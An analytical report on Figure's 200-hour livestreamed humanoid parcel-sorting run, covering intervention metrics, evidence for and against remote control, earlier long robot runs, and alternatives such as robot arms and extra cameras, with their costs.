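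Even the best model needed help about 26 times in the hour, compared with a claimed zero interventions in San Jose. The jobs and the rules for counting interventions were too different to conclude from this that Figure's robots were thousands of times more reliable. When a Figure 03 gets stuck, it resets itself and carries on, while Tommoro records an intervention if its robot is still trying when time runs out. If there had been a reset every ten minutes on the stream and each had counted as an intervention, the mean time between interventions would have been ten minutes instead of at least 200 hours.

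*Habilis-β* also shows that a robot can work faster yet need intervention more often. In simulation, Tommoro sped up the parts of its training examples in which the arms move through empty space. Output rose from 250.5 to 572.6 tasks an hour, but the time between interventions fell from 72.4 to 39.2 seconds. The success rate barely changed, so failures came more often because the robot made more attempts per hour.

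Whether that is a loss depends on whether the customer measures interventions by time or by task. By the same averages, the slower version completed about five tasks per intervention and the faster one about six. A warehouse with a fixed number of parcels would therefore need fewer interventions with the faster robot, even though they came closer together. For parcel work, packages per intervention is probably more useful than time between interventions.

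#### AGIBOT's "Worken"

In October 2026 the Chinese company AGIBOT proposed Worken, a measure for whole fleets of robots. *World’s Biggest Humanoid Robot Maker Wants To Change How We Measure Robot Work* (Koetsier, 2026) calls AGIBOT the biggest name in humanoids. AGIBOT (2026) presents Worken as a framework for measuring productive work in real-world environments. The name combines "work" and "token", the unit in which companies count the output of language models. Co-founder Peng Zhihui compared the measure to horsepower and the kilowatt-hour, according to *机器人也有“考核标准”了 智元发布首个“工时KPI”Worken* (温, 2026).

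The formula multiplies the number of active robots by their hours of autonomous work and by an efficiency ratio, which compares their output with a benchmark such as an average person's. One Worken is roughly an hour of human work. The San Jose run had one robot at the belt for 200 hours, sorting 1,248 packages an hour. Adcock's benchmark is 1,200 an hour, so the run scores 208 Worken.

The result varies a good deal with the benchmark. The run is worth 193 Worken against the intern Aimé Gérard's contest average of 1,292 packages an hour, and 277 against the Postal Service's target of 900. A careless or generous count could also treat all three robots in the cell as active, which would triple the total. O’Shei (2026), in *Measuring robot fleets by autonomous hours over shipments*, expects the human baseline to be the contentious part, since people adapt to odd packaging and a robot's ratio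 depends on how narrowly the task is defined. He also warns that powered-on time often hides interventions, resets and pauses to cool down.

Worken also barely reflects how often a robot needs help. If a robot works alone for ten minutes, needs a person for one minute, and repeats this for 200 hours, it loses only 9% of its autonomous hours, so its score falls by 9%. But someone has had to help it about 1,090 times, and no site would consider it nearly as good as a robot that runs by itself. AGIBOT's measure is useful for showing how much work a fleet has done, but a buyer would also need the number of interventions.

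Public bodies may eventually provide a common test. The Robot Report describes a proposal by NIST, the US standards agency, for a baseline humanoid benchmark, and NIST has been looking for facilities to take part. For now, makers choose which numbers to release. 虎嗅网's *人形机器人公布价格与工时，但经济账尚未落定* (2026), from a Chinese business site, found that no company had published costs, working hours, acceptable output, downtime, human takeovers and savings all for the same project. Figure has given the hours and the package count for San Jose.

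## Why some viewers suspected remote control, and the evidence on it

Some viewers suspected that somebody was steering the robots all along, which would make a count of interventions mean little. Their main evidence was that a robot sometimes raised a hand to its head, much as a person adjusts a virtual-reality headset. They took this for the movement of a hidden operator. The Rundown Robotics reports that the robots' pauses also made people suspicious.

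### The raised hand and the pauses

Adcock responded on Bloomberg Television on 15 May, about 50 hours into the run. He denied any teleoperation and said that when the robot turns left for packages, "it moves its left hand out of the way upwards", and that it does so every time. This fits the layout of the work cell, where the arm has to clear the metal wall beside the chute.

Anyone with a recording can check Adcock's explanation. If he is right, a few minutes of video should show dozens of nearly identical lifts, whereas an operator wouldn't adjust a headset every few seconds. His explanation covers only the left hand during a left turn, so a right hand raised to the head would need a different one. The regular lift removes a reason to suspect remote control, but it isn't evidence of autonomy, because a human operator would also have to clear the wall.

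The pauses are even weaker evidence of remote control. An operator might pause because the connection dropped, but Figure had reported long hesitations in its own control policies in 2025, and an automatic reset also takes several seconds. The OECD's *AI-Powered Humanoid Robots Spark Job Loss Concerns in US Logistics Warehouses* (2026) attributes the pauses to errors.

TechRadar was not convinced by the headset theory and added that Figure had "no reason to lie". That is a poor argument, because a company whose valuation depends on autonomous robots has an obvious reason to make them look autonomous.

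### Earlier demonstrations with people in control

Viewers knew the headset gesture from Tesla. At the company's 2024 robotaxi event, its Optimus humanoids served drinks and played rock, paper, scissors with guests. Tesla didn't advertise that people were remotely controlling some of the robots, but one told a guest it was "assisted by a human", according to *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

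In December 2025, a Tesla Optimus robot handing out water at a company event in Miami knocked over some bottles, raised its hands to its head and fell backwards. Electrek compared the movement to pulling an object off the face and concluded that an operator had taken off a headset while still connected. Futurism's *Not Ready Player One* quotes Cix Liv, the head of a robotics company, who thought the same. Tesla didn't respond to Quiroz-Gutierrez's request for comment, so the cause is unconfirmed. The video spread widely, and people watching Figure's stream five months later knew to look for similar gestures as possible signs of remote control.

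The robot in Miami collapsed after its gesture, as one might expect if its operator had just left. The robots in San Jose kept sorting after theirs, which rules out an operator removing the headset but not one straightening it.

Figure had already faced the same question. In March 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, responded to a video of a Helix 02 robot tidying a living room by asking, "Autonomously or remotely operated?" Adcock replied, "Fully autonomous," according to Benzinga's *Nvidia-Backed Figure Shows Humanoid Robot* (2026). In December 2025, Adcock had himself called a video of marching robots from the Chinese company UBTech computer-generated, pointing to the reflections on their heads, as Ngo (2025) reports in *‘It is fake’*. UBTech defended the footage.

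The argument continued after the run. On 18 November 2026, Musk said most humanoid demonstrations were staged, and gave the example of a robot that could no longer find an apple once someone had moved the table. Five days later, Adcock posted a 41-second clip in which a Figure 03 found the apple again after a person moved the table, according to Modern Robotics' *Leader spotlight* (2026). The clip is a reasonable answer to the charge that the robot follows a fixed script, but it doesn't rule out remote control, because a human operator would have found the apple too.

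### How teleoperation works

In a common arrangement, the operator wears a headset that shows the view from the robot's cameras. Sensors track the operator's hands, and software converts their positions into joint movements, adjusting for the robot's different arm length and range of motion. The operator watches the result through the headset and corrects the next movement. Hugging Face's *Isaac Teleop*, a guide to Nvidia's teleoperation software, lists handheld controllers, gloves, full-body tracking and foot pedals among the possible inputs.

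The viewers' theory is possible, because if an operator reaches up to straighten the headset while the tracking is on, the robot reaches for its own head.

The operator can be far away. Workers in the Philippines control robots in Japanese convenience stores, according to SlashGear's *Tesla Robot Takes A Tumble After Teleoperator Crashes Out*. But distance adds delay. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal takes at least 0.11 seconds to make the roughly 22,000-kilometre round trip between San Jose and Manila. Cameras, video compression and the headset's display might add another 0.1 seconds. If handling a package takes four corrections, and the operator waits for a new image before each one, the delays add about 0.8 seconds per package, compared with about 0.4 seconds for an operator in the next room.

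### Could the robots have picked up an operator's habits?

A robot can move like a teleoperator even when no one is controlling it, because a policy trained on demonstrations can copy habits that have nothing to do with the job. If the demonstrators always lifted an elbow before turning, the robot will probably do so too.

A robot is less likely to learn a rare habit from its training. Figure's original Helix learned roughly the average of its demonstrators' movements. If a demonstrator touched the headset once in 500 packages, moving a hand 50 centimetres from its usual position, the average would shift by only a millimetre, too little to see. Pausing to fix a headset also slows a demonstration, so Figure is more likely to have discarded it.

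The policy could still reproduce the gesture if demonstrators touched the headset mostly in one recognisable situation, such as the start of a recording. It would then repeat the movement whenever the scene looked similar. Policies trained with some newer methods also produce one plausible movement rather than an average, so a rare gesture can appear about as often as it did in the data. Figure hasn't published the training method for the May 2026 policy.

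The habits don't have to come from teleoperators either. OODA Loop's *The Robot in Your Kitchen* describes people at Figure, called pilots, who do household tasks while wearing head cameras and take care to keep their hands in view. A robot whose policy was trained on such recordings might hold its hands unusually high. System 0, the balance network, was also trained on human movement, so even a purely practical movement can look human.

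This explanation of the raised hand is possible but undocumented. Adcock said the arm needed to get out of the way, and he didn't mention imitation. Given the wall, his explanation is simpler.

### Four levels of human involvement

"Remote control" can mean anything from a person moving the arms all day to someone who helps twice in a shift. Tesla's robotaxis are an example of occasional help. The Rundown Robotics describes two cases in which a car's software stalled, the safety driver on board asked for help, and a remote operator took over the car and crashed it at low speed. Monitoring is different because staff receive images and readings but send no commands.

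| Human involvement | What a livestream could reveal | Best test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous remote control | Changes in style when operators swap, or a freeze when the link drops | Cut the network | The robot stops almost at once |
| Remote help in rare cases | A pause followed by a recovery, much like a reset | Cut the network for hours and add unfamiliar packages | The robot stays stuck when it needs help |
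| Remote monitoring only | Nothing | Inspect control logs and network traffic | Images go out but no commands come in |
| None | Nothing | Inspect logs and traffic, with an observer on site | Neither images nor commands cross the network |

Occasional help is the hardest kind to detect from a livestream. If a person stepped in for 20 seconds once every 1,000 packages, that would happen about 250 times over the whole run and take 83 minutes in total, or 0.7% of the 200 hours. The person wouldn't need a headset, because Helix accepts instructions in words. A typed command to try a different package might be enough, and no human gesture would appear on screen.

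#### Cutting the network

Briefly cutting the robots' connection would expose continuous remote control but could easily miss occasional help. If the robots needed help once every 1,000 packages on average, they would have an 81% chance of getting through a ten-minute cut without needing help.

The handovers are a further problem because they depend on signals between robots. If the test cut only the building's internet connection, the robots could still exchange these signals, but an operator elsewhere in the building could use the same local network to control them.

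The best test would be to run one robot with all its radios off for a full four-hour battery cycle, in which it would handle about 5,000 packages. A robot that needed help once every 1,000 packages on average would have less than a 1% chance of finishing without any. Figure would lose only the handovers, and a person beside the belt with an emergency stop could keep the test safe.

#### Observers, logs and surprise packages

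An observer on site can check nearby rooms for operators but can't rule out one overseas, so they also need to measure the robot's network traffic. When a robot is only being monitored, nearly all the traffic is data leaving it, while teleoperation also requires a steady stream of incoming commands.

Control logs can cover the whole run. A useful log would record the time and origin of every command, so that an outsider could compare it with the video. But Figure would be supplying the evidence about itself. It could make later edits detectable by publishing a digital fingerprint of each hour's log as soon as the hour ended, though this wouldn't catch entries that were false from the start.

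An observer could test for remote control by slipping an unusual package, such as a torn bag or a tube, into the chute unannounced. Robots that learn from demonstrations are very likely to fail on anything outside their training data, according to an MIT Technology Review report summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), whereas most people could work out how to handle such a package in a moment. If the robot got stuck, that would suggest that nobody was helping it. If it coped, the reason could be a good policy or a good operator, and only repeating the test with the network off would show which.

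### The evidence for this run

The steady pace is weaker evidence of autonomy than it seems. A single operator would have tired, but several could have worked in shifts. The exact counts that The Machine Herald collected are more than two days apart, so any variation between shifts could have averaged out. Counts for each minute would be more useful because they might show a dip whenever one operator handed over to another.

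The robots' speed is better evidence against remote control. Working by hand, the intern Aimé Gérard was only about 0.34 seconds per package faster between breaks than the robots were on average. For remote operators as quick as him to match the robots, the headset, the delays and the lack of direct touch could add no more than about 0.34 seconds per package, and the operators would have had to keep up that pace for 25 eight-hour shifts. Under the assumptions above, even an operator in the next room would be slowed by more than that.

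The repeated failed grasps and the freezes are also evidence against remote control, because a human operator would probably have tried another grip or pushed the package aside.

The robots could have worked on their own because their computing is on board. Two processors in the torso run the whole model without an external network, according to TBPN Digest (2026), a summary of an interview with Adcock. But the robots may still have had a connection, and Figure had the means to control a robot remotely, since it has used teleoperators to collect package demonstrations.

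Together, this evidence makes continuous remote control very unlikely. A team of operators would have had to work faster than seems feasible and keep quiet about it afterwards. The company almost certainly did some monitoring, since it was posting the totals, but that doesn't diminish the robots' work because a warehouse would monitor its machines too.

Occasional remote help is harder to rule out. Adcock's denial covers it, and the robots' visible struggles suggest that no helper was ready to step in quickly, but someone could still have helped after several resets had failed. Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoid robots sort packages without intervention* notes that Bloomberg's report didn't say how the robots handled jams and awkward placements, where such help would be most useful.

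If a person did help the robot remotely, the most likely time was around hour 109, when betting prices suggest it stopped for two minutes. In that time the robot could have reset itself several times, or a person could have noticed the problem, connected and freed it. Adcock's Bloomberg interview took place more than two days earlier, so it can't settle what happened. The control log for those two minutes would be better evidence about remote help than the rest of the video.

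## Whether a 24-hour humanoid run was new

Whether the San Jose run was a first depends on which of its features matter. Adcock called it "uncharted territory" when the robots passed 24 hours, but at least one other company's robot had worked that long without help more than a year earlier, and Figure itself had come within four hours of that mark in a car factory. Neither of those runs combined legs, learned control and a live audience, as the San Jose run did.

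### Figure's earlier runs

In May 2025, Adcock reported a 20-hour run on the line that builds BMW's X3, after several weeks of ten-hour shifts, according to RoboHorizon's *Figure Humanoid Robot Completes 20-Hour Shift on BMW Production Line* (2025). It is unclear how the robot recharged or whether anybody helped it. Figure's goal at the plant was zero interventions per shift, but its *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* refers to "every intervention logged", so people probably did step in at times. If the 20 hours were unaided, the company was only four hours past its own record when Adcock wrote his post. The livestream's reported intermediate goal of 20 hours may have come from the BMW run.

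Figure's first long public package-sorting run lasted an hour. On 7 June 2025 the company posted a video it described as "60 minutes of uninterrupted logistics work"; the newsletter Superintelligence reproduced the post. Longport, a financial site, describes the video as unedited. At Figure's best reported speed of 4.05 seconds per package, an hour is enough for about 890 packages, and the 2026 run had roughly 280 times as many.

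In January 2026, Figure claimed a different kind of record for a four-minute kitchen demonstration. The robot performed 61 actions in the right order, and Figure believed this was the "longest horizon" task that any humanoid had completed autonomously. A long-horizon task has many steps that depend on one another, so the robot can't stack a bowl in the cupboard if it failed to take it out of the dishwasher. If each action succeeds 99% of the time and the robot can't repair its mistakes, it completes all 61 only 54% of the time. To finish 90% of the time, it needs a success rate of 99.8% per action.

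Packages don't depend on one another like this. A robot that puts one box down the wrong way can still handle the next one correctly, so a policy that would almost never finish the kitchen task could keep sorting for a week. The livestream was a harder test of the hardware than the kitchen task, but an easier test of getting a sequence right.

Figure's February 2026 announcement is harder to reconcile with Adcock's phrase. If Figure 03 robots were already working day and night at headquarters, a 24-hour run was not new to the company by May. But The Rundown Robotics noted that Figure hadn't disclosed the robots' task, so it may not have been comparable to sorting 30,000 packages. The livestream, which was planned for eight hours and extended to 24 and then 200, had a known task and a running count.

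### Nine days on a treadmill

In October 2026, Figure ran a similar test of walking. Schock's *Dauerläufer 🤖 Figure 03* (2026) reports that a Figure 03 walked on a treadmill for nine days, covering 348 miles (560 kilometres) in about 1.2 million steps, and was still going when Adcock posted the numbers on 19 October. That works out to 2.6 kilometres an hour, about half a normal walking pace. Le Fil Robotique's *Un robot humanoïde parcourt 1,2 million de pas lors d'un test d'endurance* (2026) reports that a cable powered the robot, and that Adcock described the test as a side project meant to push the machine until something failed. heise online's *Er läuft und läuft und läuft …* (2026) notes that nothing is known about faults.

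The sorting run hardly tested the robots' legs. There were about 57 handovers, each involving two walks of perhaps ten steps, so all the robots together would have taken a little over 1,000 steps in 200 hours. The treadmill robot took about a thousand times as many, roughly what Figure estimates for its whole 11-month deployment at BMW.

The treadmill test also put all 216 hours on one robot, while three robots sharing the sorting equally would have worked 67 hours each. The difference matters for parts that wear out, such as the hypothetical part described earlier, which lasts 893 hours on average and rarely fails when new. That part is about 11 times as likely to fail in one robot working 216 hours as in any of three robots sharing 200 hours. The chance is still only about 1%, so nine days is short for a wear test.

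However, the cable eliminated battery changes and handovers, which the May run had tested. The robot also didn't use its hands. Figure says the forearm was the Figure 02's most frequent hardware failure at BMW, and walking on a treadmill puts little strain on it. Schock concludes that the test proves the joints are durable but not that the robot is useful in everyday life. That seems right, and even together the two tests don't show whether a robot can walk with a load for days. Moving parcels between two belts on battery power would test the arms, legs and handovers at once.

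### Robot arms that worked for a day

The clearest precedent for a 24-hour run came from Dyna Robotics, a startup that makes robots for businesses such as restaurants and laundromats. In April 2025, the company announced that its DYNA-1 model had folded napkins for more than 24 hours with no human intervention (Dyna Robotics, 2025). The robot was a pair of stationary arms. *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins* (Pierce, 2025) describes its task as taking a cloth napkin from a stack, folding it four times and putting it in a bin.

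The success rate was 99.4%, and the pace was 60% of a person's. Allinson (2025), in *Dyna Robotics unveils ‘breakthrough in robust, real-world embodied AI’*, reports a total of more than 700 napkins, and Pierce reports more than 850. The arms therefore finished one napkin every 100 to 125 seconds and failed on about five in the whole day.

Dyna went through stages much like Figure's. Its earlier models usually became unstable after an hour or two and needed a person to correct them. The company then achieved runs of eight hours, then 24 hours at low output, and then more than 24 hours at a high pace. Allinson attributes the improvement to a reward model, a network that scores how well the work is going, so that the policy can learn to recover from errors such as pulling up two napkins at once.

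Figure's robots handled about 36 times as many items in their first 24 hours as Dyna's, and they had to stand while working. But Dyna's task had more steps per item, and Dyna published a success rate, while Figure has not published one for its run. Dyna's napkin run was the earlier demonstration that a learned policy can do manual work for a full day without help.

Physical Intelligence came close to a full day of robot operation in November 2025. The company's *π*0.6* (2025) describes a robot making espresso drinks for 18 hours, from 5:30 in the morning to 11:30 at night. The robot had to pour liquids, wait for the grinder and the espresso machine, and wipe the machine down with a cloth after each drink. The company gives a success rate of over 90% for each stage, so some drinks probably went wrong even though the run had no interruptions. Its robots also folded 50 unfamiliar items of laundry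 in a new home and assembled 59 chocolate boxes for a factory.

Robots have been less reliable when working for real customers. Physical Intelligence also published results from Ultra, a company whose robots pack warehouse orders. One robot running the π0.6 model packed customer orders for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If that percentage is a share of time and the shift lasted eight hours, people had to help for about 17 minutes. Figure's livestream would have ended on the first day with that failure rate, but the parcels in San Jose were not being delivered to anyone.

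Long runs are easier for fixed arms because they plug into the wall and can't fall over. Dyna could run continuously on mains power, while Figure had to rotate several robots through charging. The rotation was a real achievement for legged robots, though Figure needed it only because its robots had legs and ran on batteries.

### Livestreams and trials in China

AGIBOT livestreamed its robots from a factory well before Figure's run. In July 2025, a team of its A2-W robots moved boxes between assembly stations for three hours, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai-made robots become full-time factory workers* (2025).

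On 14 April 2026, a month before the run in San Jose, four AGIBOT G2 robots completed an eight-hour livestreamed shift at a tablet factory in Nanchang, according to Our Today's *Chinese humanoid robots deployed on assembly lines for precision tasks* (2026). They picked tablets off a conveyor for final inspection. CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026) reports 2,283 tasks without an error, at 18 to 20 seconds per operation. At that speed, one robot could do at most 1,600 in eight hours, so the total must combine the work of at least two.

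This was very close to what Scott Walter asked for in May, and it took place on a working production line. The main difference is that the G2 has wheels, as Koetsier points out in *World-First*. With wheels it doesn't have to balance, but the belt job in San Jose didn't require much walking either.

AGIBOT returned to the factory from 23 to 28 June 2026. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) calls that run "continuous 24/7" validation, but AGIBOT (2026) reports just over 64 hours of operation over the six days, or about 11 hours a day. The robots completed 64,828 tasks with a 99.99% success rate, or about six failures. AGIBOT also reports more than 140 hours of cumulative operation on the line, with less than 4% lost to downtime. These results are impressive for a real factory, but they don't show that the robots ran for 24 hours without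 a break.

UBTech advertises "24/7 Continuous Operation" for the Walker S2, which changes its own battery within three minutes. This is a claim about what the robot could do, and heise online's *Working 24/7* describes such operation as possible "in principle". Changing the battery removes one reason to stop, but a timed run would also test for other failures.

The closest match to Figure's package-sorting job is a trial at a China Post centre in Guangzhou. Eight M7 robots from RobotEra have been picking up parcels, scanning them and turning them label up since March 2026, according to King of Computer Media's *China Post has begun deploying humanoid robots to sort packages* (2026). The M7 has a humanoid upper body on a fixed base. In *Humanoid robots introduced to Guangzhou parcel-sorting lines for 24/7 operations*, Luo (2026) reports a pace of 800 parcels an hour and a goal of 1,600 by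 the second quarter of 2027. These figures are probably per robot, since the goal would nearly match a human worker's pace.

King of Computer Media describes the M7s as working around the clock. If so, the trial may have passed 200 hours of service before Figure's stream began, but there is no published log to show how long the robots ran unaided. At 800 items an hour, they were about a third slower than Figure's robots. But they handled real mail, whereas experts interviewed about Figure's stream said its soft packages differed only in colour and its boxes came in two standard types.

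In August 2026, X Square Robot (2026) livestreamed a fixed six-axis arm feeding parcels at 1,816 an hour. That was 46% above Figure's average, but the result concerns speed rather than endurance.

### "We did that two years ago"

When asked about the livestream at an event in San Francisco, Agility Robotics co-founder Jonathan Hurst replied, "Congratulations. We did that two years ago." Humanoid Guide explains that he was referring to the work of Agility's two-legged robot, Digit, for customers including Amazon, the logistics company GXO and the parts maker Schaeffler.

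The date is roughly right. Fortune (2023) reported that Amazon announced in October 2023 that it would begin testing Digit, while Koetsier dates the robot's first warehouse job to late 2024. Damion Shelton, another Agility co-founder, said in an interview excerpted by OODA Loop that the company's appearance at the ProMat trade show was the first time anyone had shown humanoids doing work.

It is less clear what "that" refers to. Digit picked up and moved totes, which are rigid bins with a standard shape. It could grip each one in much the same way, and it didn't have to find a label and turn the tote over. However, Digit had to walk with its load, which Figure's robots didn't do. Hurst was comparing two humanoids that did logistics work, and he gave no length of time, number of items or number of interventions.

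His reply best answers Walter's challenge about utility, because a customer that keeps using a robot is better evidence of utility than any number of hours on a looped belt. It is a weak answer to Adcock's claim about endurance, because a robot can be useful to a customer for two hours at a time with a technician nearby. Agility could settle the endurance question by publishing a log of Digit's longest unaided run in 2024.

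### In what sense the run was a first

The table sets the runs side by side. "Continuous hours" allows for brief pauses and changes of robot.

| Run | Continuous hours | Base | Control | Robots | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyna, napkins, April 2025 | Over 24 | Fixed | Learned | One pair of arms | Company test |
| Figure, BMW line, May 2025 | 20 | Legs | Not stated | Unclear | Customer site |
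| Figure, packages, June 2025 | 1 | Legs | Learned | One | Public video |
| Physical Intelligence, espresso, November 2025 | 18 | Fixed | Learned | One | Public video |
| China Post, parcels, from March 2026 | Not published | Fixed | Learned | Eight | Customer site |
| AGIBOT, tablets, April 2026 | 8 | Wheels | Learned | Four | Livestream from customer site |
| Figure, packages, May 2026 | 200 | Legs | Learned | Team taking turns | Livestream from own building |
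| AGIBOT, tablets, June 2026 | 64 over six days | Wheels | Learned | Several | Livestream from customer site |
| Figure, treadmill, October 2026 | Over 216 | Legs | Not stated | One | Public time-lapse |
| Agility, totes, from about 2024 | Not published | Legs | Not stated | Not stated | Customer sites |

When it reached 24 hours, Figure's run appears to have been the first of that length in which legged humanoids under learned control did manual work in front of a live audience. If robots without legs count, Dyna was first by more than a year. Figure's own robots may have done it without a live audience in February, and Agility's might have done so even earlier. Ordinary factory arms run day and night, so 24 hours is unremarkable if programmed robots count.

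The record also belongs to a team taking turns, while Dyna's one pair of arms worked through the day.

Adcock's phrase "uncharted territory" was slightly premature when he wrote it, but the claim that the run was new needed fewer qualifications by the end. At 200 hours, the run was about eight times as long as Dyna's and the longest on record for any robot doing manual work under learned control, unless the machines in Guangzhou had run longer without it being reported.

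## Robot arms, scanners and human sorters as alternatives, with costs

A parcel centre that has to feed a sorting machine can hire a person, buy a humanoid, install a robot arm beside the belt, or add cameras so that nobody needs to turn parcels label-side down. Robot arms already do this job commercially, and one supplier broadcast a full shift of them working in the same month as Figure's run.

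### A fixed system at twice the speed

Plus One Robotics streamed its parcel induction system for about eight hours in May 2026, according to Inbound Logistics (2026). Robotics and Automation News reports 19,784 picks, at 2,488 an hour and 1.45 seconds each. The total and hourly rate imply a running time of seven hours and 57 minutes, so the average includes any pauses in that time. Figure's robots averaged 2.89 seconds per package, also including pauses, so the Plus One system was almost exactly twice as fast.

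The coverage doesn't give the number of arms in the system. If two arms shared the work, each took 2.89 seconds per parcel, the same as the humanoids. That would matter when comparing the machines' skill, but parcel centre operators buy the whole system and care about its total output.

It is also unclear whether the arms had to turn parcels to orient their labels. The published total is a count of picks, and the coverage doesn't mention label direction. Plus One's PickOne arm can flip parcels, but if the system on the livestream set each parcel down whichever way it came, its job was much easier than the one in San Jose, where most of the difficulty was finding and turning the label.

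Remote help is a normal part of Plus One's service. Vision Systems Design's *AI-Driven Robots Handle High-Speed Logistics Sorting and Depalletizing* describes a "crew chief" who monitors the robots over the internet day and night and can step in when the software can't handle a difficult pick. Reports of the livestream don't mention whether anyone stepped in during those eight hours.

A customer has little reason to mind if a robot arm sometimes needs human help, as long as the help is cheap. If an arm sorting 2,488 parcels an hour needed help once every 500 picks, and each request took 15 seconds (both the request rate and the duration are invented), it would use about 75 seconds of a person's time per hour. One crew chief could cover 24 arms and still be free half the time, at a cost of roughly a dollar per arm per hour. That would hardly change the price of sorting a parcel, though the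 same arrangement would have invalidated Figure's claim of autonomy.

Plus One's record with customers is better evidence of endurance. The company passed two billion picks in April 2026, doubling its count in two years, according to *Plus One Robotics Surpasses 2 Billion Picks* (2026). A billion picks in two years averages about 57,000 an hour across the fleet. At that rate, Plus One's machines handle as many items in four and a half hours as Figure's did in their whole run. Some of those picks were for unloading pallets rather than feeding sorters.

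### Cameras that read more than one side

The robots in San Jose had to turn packages label-side down because the only apparent barcode reader was under the belt. With cameras above and beside the belt as well, most packages don't need to be turned, because each camera photographs the face nearest to it and the software needs only one readable barcode.

The bottom of a package is hard to scan because the belt hides it. Five Purdue University students worked on this problem at an Amazon warehouse in Indiana, where machines scanned a code on each package and then printed and attached its shipping label (Booth, Pons and colleagues, 2022, *Amazon: Reducing Scrap on SLAM Machines*). Cameras covered the top and sides but not the bottom, and unread codes accounted for 30–50% of the packages that the machines rejected.

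The students put a camera below a gap between two sections of belt to photograph the underside of each package as it passed over. The gap was 12 millimetres wide, and they proposed widening it to 34. One camera read more than 90% of the codes that faced down. They expected two cameras to read more than 95%, and priced the parts for a two-camera system at $4,962 per machine. That price excludes the existing cameras for the other faces and the work of connecting the new ones.

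How much this helps depends on the type of package. If a label is equally likely to land on any face, and the top and side cameras read every label in view, they would miss the labels on one in six boxes and half of all bags and envelopes. Adding an underside camera that reads 90% of the labels facing down would leave 1.7% of boxes and 5% of bags and envelopes unread, without turning any of them. Figure's older robot left 5.6% of its packages unreadable in 2025 after turning them.

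Real read rates would be lower, because a camera can't smooth out a wrinkle or read a barcode folded under a flap. Figure's robot has an advantage here because it uses its hands to press crumpled plastic flat before scanning. Cameras also can't separate a heap of parcels, so a person or machine still has to pick them up one at a time.

Better scanning would help the humanoids too, because they would not have to turn the parcels. It would also remove much of the reason to buy one for this job, because simpler arms are already good at picking up a parcel and setting it down in any orientation.

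### An arm that plans where parcels go

Newer arm systems use vision-language models, which interpret images and text together, to decide what the arm should do. *Hugin* (Sun, Zhou et al., 2026) describes a system at the Chinese delivery company JD Logistics. It occupies about 70 square metres and has an arm, compartments of incoming packages, cages for outgoing ones, and several cameras that each cover a different part.

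The model uses all the images to plan each move. It has to choose the fullest compartment, take the package nearest that compartment's exit and put it in the cage with the most free space. Conventional control software then carries out the movements. The destination therefore depends on free space rather than an address, and the system doesn't turn packages to position their labels.

General-purpose models did very poorly at this. GPT-5.5 produced a fully correct plan in 0.7% of test cases. Training an open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on 2,000 real examples raised its score to 63.6%, and the Hugin method raised it to 78.8%. Hugin breaks each example into simple facts, such as how many packages a compartment holds, and recombines them into new examples for which a program can compute the correct plan. During training, it also rewards the model for relating the task to all the images, not just the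 first few.

In a live test on more than 15,000 packages, 73.1% of the plans were correct. On the benchmark, one wrong step fails the whole plan, though a package may still reach an acceptable cage after a mistake. Even so, a system that gets more than a quarter of its plans wrong needs a way to catch the errors. Sun and colleagues don't report how fast the arm worked. A parcel centre buying today would be safer with a simpler induction arm.

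The model also coped with new layouts, which is the more interesting result for this comparison. It scored 85.9% and 74.3% on two workstations absent from its training, against 75.8% and 80.1% on two that were included. Robot arms, like humanoids, can use software that adapts to a new site, although somebody still has to install and calibrate the arm there.

### The case for a general-purpose robot

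Figure's case for humanoids is that they fit into what Contrary Research calls "a world optimized for the human form". A humanoid can stand where the worker stood, so the sorting centre doesn't have to move the chute or rebuild the line. If parcel volumes fall, the robot could in principle walk to a truck and unload it.

Robot arms often need more space. O'Brien (2026) explains in *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet* that earlier industrial robots are typically so large and fast that sites have to fence them off from workers. But sites may have to separate humanoids from workers too. In the same report, Agility's Jonathan Hurst said that upcoming versions of Digit would be able to work alongside people, which suggests that customers couldn't yet rely on this in June 2026. A 60-kilogram machine is also a hazard if it can fall over.

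A humanoid that fits an existing station may still need months of adjustment before it can work there at full speed. One of RobotEra's humanoids started at about 100 items an hour in a logistics centre and took half a year of adjustment to reach 1,200, the pace of a skilled worker, according to 虎嗅网. The cost of that engineering has to be set against any savings on building work.

#### What Helix 2.5 adds

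The best test of Figure's argument so far is the trial of Helix 2.5 in 30 rented homes. It succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts (56%), according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). Adcock called working in unseen places "the holy grail for robotics".

To pass, a robot tidying a living room had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, and any safety intervention by a person counted as a failure, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. The robots succeeded at making beds 67% of the time but at tidying toys only 40%, according to Hart (2026) in *Robot Cleaning Service Gatsby Launches at $150 Per Clean*.

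The toy score understates how reliably the robot handles each toy. A robot that handles 93.7% of toys correctly will clear a room of 14 toys only 40% of the time, if each toy is an independent chance to fail. That 93.7% is close to the 94.4% barcode success rate of Figure's older parcel policy. The robot may therefore have been about as reliable per object in an unfamiliar home as its predecessor was at a familiar conveyor, which is impressive. The comparison is rough because the robot can pick up a toy again if it drops it on the way to the basket.

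However, only the homes and the objects were new to the robot. Figure had trained it on all three chores elsewhere, and it used a separate policy for each, built from one base model, according to *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026). The test therefore supports the claim that a robot can do a familiar job in a new place, but it doesn't show that a parcel-sorting robot can start unloading trucks without new training data.

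爱范儿 reports that Helix 2.5 used half as much task data to match the success rate Helix 02 had achieved at a single site it was trained in, which suggests that the data may get cheaper. For a parcel company with 50 similar centres, that could be worth more than a robot's ability to make a bed, but a buyer would first want to see the robot do the parcel job in several of those centres.

### What an hour at the belt costs

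Published estimates of a humanoid's cost range from $2 to more than $35 an hour (Minevich, 2026, *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?*). The lowest figure, from the consultancy Roland Berger, covers energy, software, network and scheduled maintenance, but not the robot itself. Most of the remaining disagreement is about how many hours the robot works.

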